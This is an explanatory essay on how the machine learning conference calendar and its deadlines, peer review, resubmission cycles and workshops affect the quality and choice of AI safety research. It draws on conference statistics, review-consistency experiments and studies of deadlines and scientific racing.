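# Do machine learning conference deadlines help or harm AI safety research?

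## How the conference calendar works

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the three leading general conferences in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems. Each meets once a year and has a fixed deadline for submitting papers. Many researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, write papers for these conferences and plan their projects around the deadlines. They disagree about whether this is good for the research.

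The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held its forty-third meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) holds its fortieth in December 2026, split between Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, according to its *2026 Conference* page. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) will hold its fifteenth in April 2027. ICLR describes a five-day programme of invited talks, short oral presentations and poster sessions, with workshops on the last two days. At poster sessions, authors stand beside a printed summary of their paper and answer questions. ICLR (2026) counted almost 10,000 participants at the 2026 meeting, about 7,000 of them in person.

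None of the three is a safety conference. ICML's call for papers lists safety under "trustworthy machine learning", along with fairness, privacy and several other topics. A safety paper therefore has the same deadline and reviewer pool as papers on other machine learning topics, and competes with them for acceptance.

In most sciences the main publication is the journal article, but in computer science it is the conference paper, and machine learning has kept that practice. The usual justification is speed. A conference needs a programme by a certain day, so its reviewers have to finish, while a journal editor can always ask for another round of revisions. Custom also plays a part, since authors send their best work where colleagues already look for it, and employers learn which names to look for on a CV. The main machine learning journals have rolling submission, meaning they take papers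 at any time of year. NeurIPS (2026) has given 88 papers from three such journals a slot at its December meeting, compared with the more than 5,000 papers its main track accepted the year before.

### Main track, workshop, preprint, forum post

Papers accepted to a conference's main track go through peer review, appear in a formal published volume and count most for careers. Review at ICML and ICLR is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) describes a process in which about three reviewers read each submission in full and a more senior researcher, called an area chair, weighs their scores. In a post explaining its submission rules for 2027, ICLR says one purpose of peer review is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power, though it acknowledges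 that the true impact of research often becomes clear only years later.

A workshop is a one-day meeting on a narrow subject, attached to one of the conferences, with its own later deadline and lighter review. NeurIPS (2026) is hosting 102 workshops. It suggested a deadline of 29 August for workshop papers, almost four months after the main-track deadline, and required organisers to answer authors by 29 September. ICML suggested 24 April and required answers three weeks later, by 15 May. A workshop paper counts for less on a CV than a main-track paper. But under ICML's rules, a paper shown at a workshop without published proceedings remains eligible for the main track, so authors can try out an early version on a specialist audience first.

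A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the site arXiv, without waiting for peer review, so it can be online within days. ICML and ICLR both let authors post a preprint while the paper is under review, though ICML forbids them to advertise it as a submission. No reviewer has vouched for a preprint, so its effect on a career depends on who reads and cites it.

The fastest and least formal route is a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss work on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Posts need no formal peer review and can go up the day they are finished. A post can be a partly developed argument or a list of objections, which no conference's main track would accept. Commenters often know the subject well, but few hiring committees outside that community give a post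 much weight.

Many results pass through several of these stages. An idea can start as a forum post in spring, become a preprint and a workshop poster by winter, and appear in a conference's main track the following year.

### One year of deadlines

The main-track paper deadlines in 2026 were 28 January for ICML, 6 May for NeurIPS and 25 September for ICLR. ICML's next deadline is 22 January 2027. The gaps between these deadlines are 98, 142 and 119 days, so a team submitting a new paper to every one would have between 14 and 20 weeks for each, including writing.

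Deadlines are firm, and ICML states in its call for papers that "in no circumstances will extensions be given". They are set "Anywhere on Earth", which means they pass only when the date ends in the world's last time zone, twelve hours behind Greenwich. Each conference asks for an abstract before the full paper, so the work has to take shape slightly earlier. In 2026, ICML required abstracts five days before the paper deadline and closed the author list at that point, allowing later changes only in exceptional cases.

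Researchers who look beyond the big three conferences face deadlines that are closer together. The team behind ML Cloud, a computing cluster for AI researchers at the University of Tübingen in Germany, tracks nineteen conferences. Its list puts a deadline for COLM, a conference on language models, on 31 March 2026, between ICML's and NeurIPS's, and one for AAAI, a general AI conference, on 28 July, between NeurIPS's and ICLR's. The team keeps the list to avoid scheduling regular maintenance when users are rushing to submit. Deadline culture, the habit of choosing, timing and finishing projects to fit conference submission dates, therefore also affects how the cluster is maintained.

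### One paper, from submission to presentation

NeurIPS, for example, lists every step of its 2025 cycle. Authors registered an abstract by 11 May and uploaded the full paper by 15 May. Reviewers worked from 29 May to 2 July. From 24 to 30 July, authors wrote a rebuttal, a reply in which they can correct misreadings and report extra experiments. They could then discuss the points with reviewers for another week. NeurIPS announced decisions on 18 September. Authors whose papers were accepted submitted a final version by 23 October and presented it in San Diego between 3 and 5 December.

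Decisions came 126 days after submission, and presentations began 76 days after that. The whole process took 202 days, or between six and seven months, not counting the research itself. The workshop route took about half as long. A paper submitted on the suggested date of 22 August received a decision by 22 September and was presented on 6 or 7 December.

A wait of six or seven months is long in this field. In *Position*, an essay arguing that the present conference model cannot last, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) say that AI results often stay useful for less than seven months and that work is commonly out of date by the time it is presented. They did not measure the lag directly, and preprints make it matter much less, since anyone can read a posted paper months before the poster session. The wait still delays in-person conversations and the formal decision on the paper, which is what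 counts for a job application.

### After a rejection

About three-quarters of submissions fail. For their authors the next deadline tends to be very close.

| Decision from | Decision date | Next main-track deadline | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 18 September 2025 | ICLR 2026, 24 September 2025 | 6 |
| ICLR 2026 | 22 January 2026 (scheduled) | ICML 2026, 28 January 2026 | 6 |
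| ICML 2026 | 30 April 2026 | NeurIPS 2026, 6 May 2026 | 6 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 24 September 2026 | ICLR 2027, 25 September 2026 | 1 |
| ICLR 2027 | 16 December 2026 (scheduled) | ICML 2027, 22 January 2027 | 37 |

The ICML decision date comes from the conference listing *ICML 2026*, and the other dates come from the conferences' own pages, including ICLR's for 2026. The gap after ICLR 2026 may have been shorter than six days, because the organisers extended the last stage of review after someone leaked the names of authors and reviewers partway through the process (ICLR, 2026). In autumn 2026, authors had less time than the table suggests, because ICLR required abstracts by 18 September. An author who hoped to resubmit a rejected NeurIPS paper straight to ICLR had to register it there six days before learning of the rejection.

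This timing makes resubmitting a rejected paper to the next conference the easy choice. ICML bars authors from submitting the same paper to two venues at once, but a rejection frees the paper shortly before the next conference's deadline. In September 2025, a researcher whose paper NeurIPS had rejected could make light repairs and submit to ICLR within the week, or revise properly and wait 126 days for the ICML deadline, while other groups might publish something similar. New reviewers may also like the paper better, since two sets of reviewers often disagree.

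Six days overstates the rush, because NeurIPS authors could start answering their reviews on 24 July, eight weeks before the decision, and those with poor scores could begin revising then. Some authors withdraw before a decision, and at ICLR 2026 they withdrew 5,042 papers, a quarter of the total. ICLR does not give their reasons, but the most likely one is discouraging reviews.

The delays add up for a paper that needs several attempts. Suppose that, on the dates above, its authors submitted it to NeurIPS in May 2025, then to ICLR in September, and then to ICML, which accepted it. They would have waited 350 days for an acceptance, and the paper would have been under review for all but twelve of those days. They would have presented it in Seoul in July 2026, nearly fourteen months after first submitting it.

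Resubmission also increases the number of papers under review. Suppose a conference circuit receives 1,000 new papers each round and accepts a quarter of everything it reviews, and half of the rejected papers come back the next round. The number under review settles at 1,600, including 600 resubmissions. If every rejected paper came back until it got in, the number would be 4,000. The actual resubmission rate is not public, but the organisers know the pattern. A talk at the NeurIPS session *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025) listed repeated review of the same paper among the system's inefficiencies. ICLR's post on its 2027 rules mentions junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that they are resubmitting after poor reviews.

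### How many papers

The main track of NeurIPS 2025 received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). This left 16,285 papers without a place six days before the deadline of another conference, which received 19,525 submissions. It is unclear from these totals how many of the 16,285 papers were among them.

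ICLR received 19,525 submissions for 2026, 68% more than the 11,603 for 2025. It accepted 5,355 of them, or 27.4%, down from 32% in 2025. Among papers that stayed in until a decision, it accepted 39%. For NeurIPS 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues report 30,709 submissions, up 42% in a year and more than three times the 9,122 of 2021. Raffel, in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, gives a rougher figure of "around 40,000", which is hard to reconcile with theirs. For ICML 2026, Voss (2026), in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*, reports a study covering 24,661 submissions, which may not be all the conference received.

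ICLR 2027 looks set to be much larger than any of these. Arbuzov and colleagues, citing a report in *Nature*, expect more than 60,000 submissions, and Hiemstra (2026) gives 60,000 in a social media post. Neither figure is official. A figure of about 56,000 also circulates, but it seems to come from misreading a table attached to Hiemstra's post. The table's last entry, in the row for 2026, is 55,972. This is probably the running total since 2013, because ICLR's own count for 2026 is 19,525.

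ICLR attributes much of the growth in submissions to the number of people entering the field, and some of the recent surge to AI tools that let almost anyone produce something that looks like a paper. For 2027 it capped submissions at twenty per author. An author who has never published at a major conference may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors.

### The dispute

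Defenders of the calendar point out that research has no natural stopping point. A deadline fourteen weeks away forces a team to settle on a question it can answer, run the experiment it has been putting off and write up the argument for strangers to criticise. Four months later the team has judgments from experts outside its own circle and, if the paper gets in, readers across the whole field. ICLR's organisers similarly argue that peer review gives people a reason to make their findings robust before presenting them. Critics reply that the deadline also limits which questions researchers ask. A team that must have something by May will choose an incremental paper, one that adds a small, predictable step to known work, while foundational alignment research, the slow conceptual and theoretical work on how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, can go years without yielding anything to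 submit. Chen and colleagues add that a first rejection often leaves a paper with too little novelty for the next conference, and that fierce competition discourages risk. Critics can also point to signs of haste in submissions. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, found twenty papers at ICLR 2027 with results marked as placeholders or left blank, though he does not say what caused this. In its call for the same conference, ICLR told experienced authors that it most wants "your slow science".

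## What a deadline does to a research project

Most empirical machine learning projects follow the same steps with or without a deadline: someone chooses a question, runs experiments, checks the results and writes them up. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) describes an exploratory phase of quick experiments to see which ideas look promising, then an execution phase that takes up most of the project. Writing a paper takes another two to four weeks or more. Perez works at the AI company Anthropic and supervises many newcomers to alignment research.

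With a fixed deadline, more time on one of these phases leaves less for the others. The shortest gap between main-track deadlines in 2026 was 14 weeks. A team that spends five of those weeks exploring and four writing has five left for the experiments its paper will depend on. If it explores for only one week, it has nine weeks for those experiments.

### Choosing the question

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda (2025), who studies the inner workings of neural networks and has supervised more than twenty papers, describes a typical project as a mess of results, confusions and loose ends that rarely feels done. He tells researchers to reduce it to one to three specific claims on a single theme, each with strong evidence, and to drop the rest or move it to an appendix. Readers rarely remember more than a few sentences, so authors need to choose what those sentences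 will be.

Nanda suggests judging whether a project is ready to write up by listing what the team has learned, showing the list to someone else and asking how comfortable the team would be defending each item. A team could do this at any time, but a deadline sets the date. That may be enough to make people who always want to run one more experiment decide whether to write up.

Some safety programmes use conference dates in this way. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, reviewed a four-month extension of its programme that ran from April to July 2024 and included deadlines for NeurIPS and an ICML workshop. It reported that such deadlines tend to shape participants' "approach and focus". It also said that participants tended to concentrate on hands-on tasks, and that many would benefit from aligning their project timelines with conference deadlines. LASR Labs,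 a similar programme in London, contrasts itself with programmes built around "open-ended exploration" and has each team of three or four people work towards a paper from the start.

Critics object to this narrowing. Lee (2018), in *Submit to journals*, argued that treating conferences as the default place to submit limits a project to about three months, so researchers look for questions that fit. Letting an unfinished project slip to the next conference does not solve this, she wrote, because someone who had planned for six months would have asked a different question. Bengio (2020), in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, recalled students asking him, two months before a deadline, for an idea they could finish in time. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was then on the NeurIPS advisory board and the ICLR board.

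Both relied on what they had seen around them and did not count projects. They were also writing about machine learning in general, and Bengio's post predates his turn to AI safety. But safety researchers submit to the same conferences on the same dates, so the pressure to pick a question that fits the deadline should apply to them too. Nanda's advice to beginners gives some idea of the projects that result. He suggests choosing one whose story will be obvious, such as showing that a new method beats the best existing one on a given measure. That makes sense for someone learning to write papers, but such a project comes close to the definition of an incremental paper.

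### Running the experiments

Perez's advice shows that a team can work fast without a deadline. He designs experiments to take no more than about 16 hours, so that a researcher can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and have the next one ready by night. He first tries each idea in the form that takes the least effort, often by sending between ten and a hundred messages to a chatbot. He thinks a researcher is doing very well when the weekly meeting is too short to discuss all the new results. He also calls working at a sustainable pace "a particular luxury" of research, because researchers don't face the immediate deadlines that product engineers do.

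A conference date may add little urgency for a team with a supervisor like this. It probably matters more to people who work alone or seldom see their mentor, as many participants in the MATS extension did.

Conference deadlines also cause problems that a private deadline would not, because everyone has the same deadline. Lee described researchers working into the night and straining their shared computers before a major deadline. Afterwards she saw weeks of low use. Colleagues who could have read a draft were busy finishing their own papers. Renting computing power eases the strain on computers for those who can pay, since a team can use 32 chips for half an hour instead of two chips for eight hours, but it doesn't give colleagues more time to read drafts.

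### Checking the results

Lee warned that pressure to submit can make researchers skip critical experiments. Bengio similarly complained about "half-baked work" and added that authors often do not fix a paper properly even after a conference accepts it, because they have moved on to the next one.

Thorough checking takes a lot of time. Nanda advises authors to verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least three-quarters of them, and to rebuild the most important ones in a different way if they can. If a new method changes several things at once, he wants them to remove one change at a time to see which matter (ablation). Once the claims are clear, he suggests running a more decisive experiment, perhaps with more models or larger samples. Much of this work comes late in a project, when a team facing a deadline has the least time.

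Machine learning papers often seem to lack such checks, though deadlines are only one possible reason. In 2018 Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised a trend of papers failing to identify the source of their improvements, which an ablation would test for. VentureBeat reported in 2020 that they blamed this partly on a shortage of reviewers caused by the field's rapid growth, and partly on short-term rewards such as acceptance at a leading conference. Lipton later proposed that the field stop publishing papers for a year, to give people time to think without "sprinting/hustling/spamming" toward deadlines.

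One harm comes from the fixed dates themselves. A team that needs three more weeks to finish its checks must either submit the paper as it is or wait months for the next main-track deadline. At a venue with rolling submission, it could finish the checks and submit three weeks later.

### Writing it up

Lee wanted researchers to stop letting conference deadlines decide when a project starts and ends. Like the defenders of deadlines, she still recommended using them as motivation to write up results and to set goals within larger bodies of work.

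Writing a paper also shows researchers what they don't yet understand. Nanda says he has often properly understood an idea only after writing it up, because writing exposed gaps in his thinking. Perez finds that authors who already have their main results discover while writing that they need more experiments to know what is going on, which is partly why he allows several weeks for writing.

How much a deadline helps depends on when the team starts writing. A team that finds a gap in its work on the last night can only admit it in the paper or hope that reviewers miss it. Nanda recommends switching to writing a month before a conference deadline, which would leave time to fill such gaps, but Lee has seen people leave the writing to the last hours.

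Nanda also tells the people he mentors to spend most of a project doing the best science they can, and to decide only near the end how to present it to a conference. If the changes they make for reviewers leave the paper worse, they can undo them before posting the preprint. With this method, a deadline shapes the last month of a project and has much less influence on the research question. It would not have helped Bengio's students, who were working to a deadline before they had a question. Nanda acknowledges that he is in a fortunate position and that a first or second paper at a top conference can matter a great deal to a junior researcher.

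MATS has some figures on research output, but they are little help in judging the effect of deadlines because there was no comparison group working without them. About 75% of participants in the 2024 extension published their results in some form, which could be a blog post or a code repository. MATS reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed or conference paper, but it describes this in one place as a share of all participants and in another as a share of those who published, which would be about 43% of the total. Of the 36 participants, 18 answered the follow-up survey. Participants gave much of the credit for their output to the extra time. After the ten-week main programme, they generally felt that they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results.

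### Do deadlines help people finish?

For two decades, the best-known evidence that deadlines help came from two studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) followed 99 professionals on a semester-long course who had to write three short papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other section chose their own, and would lose 1% of the grade for each day a paper was late. Although they gained nothing by choosing early dates, only 27% of them chose the last day for all three papers. The section with imposed deadlines did better, averaging 88.76 on the papers against 85.67, and 86 against 77 on a final project. Each rule applied to a whole section, so some other difference between the two groups could have contributed.

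In the other study, a randomised experiment, 60 students proofread three dull, meaningless texts, each with 100 planted errors. They earned ten cents for every error they found and lost a dollar for every day they were late. Students with weekly deadlines found the most errors and had the shortest delays. Those who set their own deadlines came next, and those with a single deadline after three weeks did worst. The weekly group reported spending 84 minutes on the task, compared with 51 for the single-deadline group.

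The proofreading result has not held up. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, repeated the experiment with 124 participants and doubled both the pay and the penalties. They found no significant differences in errors found, days late or earnings. An almost identical run with 120 people in 2024 gave the same result. Fewer than half of the participants in the later run finished all three texts, whereas the original study did not mention any dropouts. The original authors could not supply their instructions, so the experiments may differ in ways nobody can check. *Psychological Science*, which published the original study, published the replication in August 2026. Hyndman and Bisin did not try to repeat the classroom study.

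Bisin and Hyndman also describe two experiments in which deadlines did harm. In one, Burger and colleagues offered participants $95 for logging 75 hours of study over five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% did when they also had to meet weekly targets. In the other, which was their own earlier experiment, Bisin and Hyndman paid only for completed tasks and accepted nothing late. Participants with deadlines did worse because they put off the work until the date was close, then found they had misjudged how hard it was. A conference submission is similar in some ways, since the date is firm and an unfinished paper has little chance of acceptance.

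None of these experiments closely resembles research. The participants knew exactly what to do, and most of them had much less at stake than a researcher whose career depends on papers. A researcher who misses one conference deadline can also submit to another conference a few months later. More importantly, nobody in these experiments had to choose or narrow a question, so the results cannot show whether deadlines help with that. The results do weaken the claim that deadlines help people finish. Hyndman and Bisin accept that intermediate deadlines make people complete tasks earlier, but they found no improvement in overall performance.

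### Racing against rivals

The strongest evidence that haste harms science comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Each structure has objective scores for how well it fits the experimental data, so they could measure quality without relying on opinions or citations. They also estimated how promising each structure had looked before work on it began, by predicting its citations from what was already known about the protein.

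Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists completed these structures more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Hill and Stein explain this with a model in which each team weighs the benefit of improving its work against the risk that a rival will publish first. In the model, teams rush important problems most because those problems attract more rivals.

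Another possible explanation is that important proteins are harder to study. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures and who care less about publishing first. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among these groups, as we would expect if racing lowers quality. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment across several sciences, varying how competitive a project appeared. Researchers worked faster and did fewer quality checks when they believed competition was strong. Later teams made up most of the lost quality in the archive, but usually by running new experiments. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

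These biologists were hurrying because a rival might publish on any day, not because they had to meet a fixed date. A conference treats a paper submitted three weeks early the same as one submitted on the last night, so a deadline might even give competing teams a reason to keep working. Lee acknowledged, against her own argument, that deep learning may be so competitive that the three-month cycle makes projects longer, but she doubted it, given how many people she saw in the office past midnight. Even with deadlines, a team that fears being beaten can post a preprint at any time, so abolishing conference deadlines would leave much of the racing in place.

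Racing may also be less common in AI safety than in structural biology. In 2024, Perez told newcomers that they are "almost never actually scooped", because so few people work on the same alignment problems. Popular topics may be more crowded now. If Hill and Stein's model applies to safety, rushed work should be concentrated in those topics.

### Fellowships and university admissions

Many people enter AI safety through fellowships, which have their own end dates. The main MATS programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Winter 2024* page. In the January to March 2026 round, one team spent about five of its twelve weeks exploring before settling on a project. One participant estimated that most other teams spent two weeks or less. The next NeurIPS deadline came more than a month after the main programme ended, and many participants submitted papers during the extension. All the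 teams faced the same conference calendar, so the difference in how long they explored must have come from something else, most likely their mentors' preferences.

LASR Labs gave its summer 2026 participants one week to assess a handful of projects and then 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. It acknowledges that learning to judge which projects are promising often takes many years. Since a preprint counts as a finished paper, a team can complete the programme without meeting any conference deadline.

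University admissions put similar pressure on students. On 16 October 2026, Han Xiaoguang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and more than 100 other academics in computing and AI launched a "slow research" initiative in China. They asked universities to stop using the number of papers as a test for graduate admission. *A “Slow Research” Initiative and a Group of Undergraduates Who Cannot Slow Down* (Hou, 2026) reports that Han had interviewed a third-year undergraduate who was first author of a paper submitted to ICLR. A doctoral student had supplied the idea. The undergraduate had completed the experiments in two months but could not clearly explain what problem the paper addressed or why it mattered.

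Students soon turned against the initiative. Some saw academics who had rejected them among the signatories, and suspected that these academics expected their own applicants to have papers. Huang Yating, who studies education at Zhejiang University, told Hou that a project often takes six months to a year from first reading to acceptance. Students need something to show before the summer admissions camps in their third year, and the camps would be no later if every conference dropped its deadline.

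## What reviews and workshops give back

Defenders of the conference calendar say that feedback from outside experts is one of its main benefits. The value of that feedback depends on its timing and quality.

### When the feedback arrives

Main-track reviews take more than two months. NeurIPS authors who submitted by 28 May 2021 received their first reviews on 3 August, 67 days later (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Almost every paper had at least three reviews by then. In 2025 the wait was 70 days. A good review can still improve the paper or prompt another experiment, but it comes too late to change the research question.

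Many authors find reviews useful. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, cite a survey by Frachtenberg and Koster of authors with accepted papers at 56 computer science conferences. About 34% called their reviews very helpful for improving the paper, 53% somewhat helpful and 13% not helpful at all. The survey left out people whose papers were rejected, who may have been less satisfied. Rastogi and colleagues asked NeurIPS 2021 authors whether the reviews had changed their opinion of their own paper. At least 30% thought better of it, even among those whose papers NeurIPS later rejected. But the response rate was only 12.3%, and a higher opinion of a paper doesn't show that the reviews improved it.

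Workshops return decisions sooner than conferences do. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers research on how neural networks work internally, scheduled decisions for 12 June, 35 days after its 8 May paper deadline, and its meeting for 10 or 11 July (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*). The scheduled wait between deadline and decision was 23 days for Trustworthy AI for Good (*ICML 2026 Workshop*) and 24 days for Regulatable ML in 2025 (*Call for Papers*).

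The interpretability workshop's deadline fell two days after the NeurIPS main-track deadline, and the workshop's organisers welcomed papers already under review at NeurIPS. A team could submit the same paper to both and discuss it with specialists in Seoul while waiting for NeurIPS. The organisers invited work at any stage, but the dates suited a finished paper better than an early draft.

### Writing for strangers

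Researchers who post on the Alignment Forum have argued for years about whether peer review is worth the effort. Those in favour say that writing for reviewers forces them to think more clearly. Someone who writes only for a friendly community can easily believe they are making progress when an outside reviewer would see that the work is incomplete or repeats older research. Papers also reach people with useful expertise the author has never met, and they give junior researchers a record that outsiders understand.

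The main objection to writing for conferences is the time it takes. Opponents think it could halve the time some people have left for finding things out and explaining them to colleagues. They expect more harm when it also affects what people choose to work on. They add that much important technical work makes sense only to specialists. Climate modellers, for example, need to spend most of their time talking to other climate modellers in their own jargon. An author who wants outside readers can write a plain blog post in far less time, or post a preprint. One alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience has written posts for neuroscientists and emailed them questions, and believes that more of them know the ideas than if the same time had gone into papers. Supporters of publishing reply that few people are so proactive.

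Neither side has measured these effects. Both accept that preprints are a good start, so the dispute is about what review adds. Much of the improvement in the authors' thinking comes while they are trying to satisfy a stranger, before any reviewer sees the paper. A preprint written to the same standard would bring that improvement without a deadline. But only an outside reader who knows enough can raise the objections the authors failed to foresee.

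Conferences can't always supply reviewers who know a paper's subject. In *Want Better ML Reviews?*, Zhong (2026) argues that some conferences now fill their reviewer pools by requiring authors to review, including people who contributed only a narrow piece of a paper. AAAI told its 2026 reviewers to "do your best" with papers outside their expertise. Therefore, some safety papers will probably get reviewers who are new to the subject.

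### How much depends on luck

NeurIPS has twice tested how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with more papers, without telling the committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer and colleagues reported similar results.

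| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Papers turned down that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of papers mainly because both rejected most of them. In 2021 both committees accepted 99 papers, and only one accepted another 203. Disagreement falls to 16% if a paper that one area chair had marked as borderline counts as agreement. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. They agreed even less on which papers to pick for special presentation, choosing 29 and 25 with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make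 more arbitrary choices.

Reviewers seem better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. Cortes and Lawrence found that about half of the variation in scores reflected the individual reviewer's taste. Accepted papers' scores had no significant correlation with their citation counts seven years later, but higher scores did go with more citations among 680 rejected papers they traced to other venues. Citations measure how much attention a paper got, not whether it was right.

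In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public reviews to estimate how often a second ICLR committee would disagree with the first. The estimate was 20% to 25% between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend, even though submissions rose from 489 to 11,663. The true figure may be higher, because the method somewhat understated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

A rejection therefore provides very little information about the quality of a borderline paper, and a hiring committee that counts acceptances is partly measuring luck. The comments can still be useful, because two reviewers who disagree about whether to accept a paper can both find a real mistake in it.

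### Reviewers' workload

Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took 184,000 hours, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. Three-quarters of that time went to papers that NeurIPS rejected, though their authors may still have used the comments.

The number of reviewers has grown faster than submissions at two major conferences, according to official counts collected in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). Between 2024 and 2025, ICLR submissions rose by 60% while its list of reviewers doubled, and NeurIPS submissions rose by 38% while its list grew by half. The number of area chairs grew more slowly than submissions, so the load per area chair rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1 at ICLR and from 11.2 to 13.0 at NeurIPS. Area chairs can overrule a bad review, so each paper now has less protection against one. The counts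 don't measure how many hours reviewers and area chairs worked or how much they knew.

Evidence on the reviews themselves is mixed. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, finds that ICLR has kept to about four reviews per paper since 2021, but reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, measured how much each review covered, whether it suggested concrete changes and whether it pointed to specific parts of the paper. They found no consistent decline over the years in the typical review at ICLR, NeurIPS and a reviewing service for language research.

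These measures don't assess whether a reviewer was right, so a confident-sounding review full of references to the paper would score well even if it missed the main flaw. The fall in confidence that Gan reports is more worrying for a specialised field such as safety, since it could mean more papers go to reviewers who don't know the subject.

Reviewers have deadlines too. In 2014, reviews that came in late were shorter and less confident than the others, and they gave higher scores.

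### Mistakes that get through

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) lists papers that passed review, some of them prize winners, and later drew serious criticism. In 2022, ICML gave an outstanding paper award to a paper on a method for training AI models without exposing private data. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative.

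Another case, closer to alignment, involves a formula in an influential OpenAI paper on training language models from human feedback. The formula was meant to calculate how far a model's behaviour shifts when it generates several answers and keeps only the best. Other researchers used it to study what happens when a model is optimised too strongly for a high score from an imperfect stand-in for human approval. It later turned out to give an upper limit, not the exact value. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has checked whether this changes the earlier results.

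Some researchers argue that reviewers, who have a few weeks at most, can't be expected to find deep flaws, and that conferences do little about flaws found later. The largest conferences can't make authors withdraw or correct a paper after acceptance. Critics often turn to blogs or social media, where no independent expert checks what they write. One researcher found that a new training method had outperformed only a poorly tuned baseline, but described the error only on Twitter, thinking the field would not value a paper about it.

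Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a separate track for such criticism, with its own peer review and as much prestige as the main track. The track would also cover papers whose results hold up but whose explanations do not, including some that Lipton and Steinhardt criticised in 2018. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly individual cases, so it can't show how common serious errors are, but it does show that acceptance is weak grounds for trusting a safety result and that a careful reader who finds a mistake has little reason to write it up.

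### How workshops work

Conferences choose workshops by competition, and the number of rooms limits how many they can accept. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals for 2026, or 22%, after at least two reviewers assessed each. ICLR (2026) accepted 40 of 135. At ICML, the two workshop chairs made the choice themselves, as Neu and Paquette explain in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*. They narrowed 247 proposals to about 70 that they thought would all be great, then cut these to 44, partly based on personal taste. At least 60 proposals had some form of "agentic AI" in the title.

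A small field can't be sure of getting a workshop every year. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei gave the lack of a "consistent, dedicated venue" as a reason for holding their workshop on technical tools for governing AI. It took place at ICML in 2025 and 2026. MIRI, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes in its *Summary* (2026) six papers that its governance team had at the second meeting. One discusses how governments could lose the option of controlling AI if they wait too long, a subject that many main-track reviewers would have trouble judging.

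Workshops on popular safety subjects are now very large. The first Agents in the Wild workshop, on the safety and security of AI systems that act on their own, received 235 submissions at ICLR 2026 and expected 800 people, according to ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild*. A second followed at ICML, and NeurIPS is hosting a third in December. The interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025 drew more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

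Growth in submissions has made it harder to keep out poor work. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) report in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* that submissions to the workshop, which they chair, rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The venue had room for about 200 posters, so the other papers that met the standard became virtual posters. The chairs rejected 59 submissions before review for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references.

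The chairs also ran every paper and review through software that detects AI-written text. In 2026 it flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and the entire text of 17%. For 24 papers that appeared to be mostly AI-written and had both a human and an AI-written review, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. The software detects AI-like style, so a flagged paper isn't necessarily bad. But authors who want feedback from a specialist may get an AI-written review instead.

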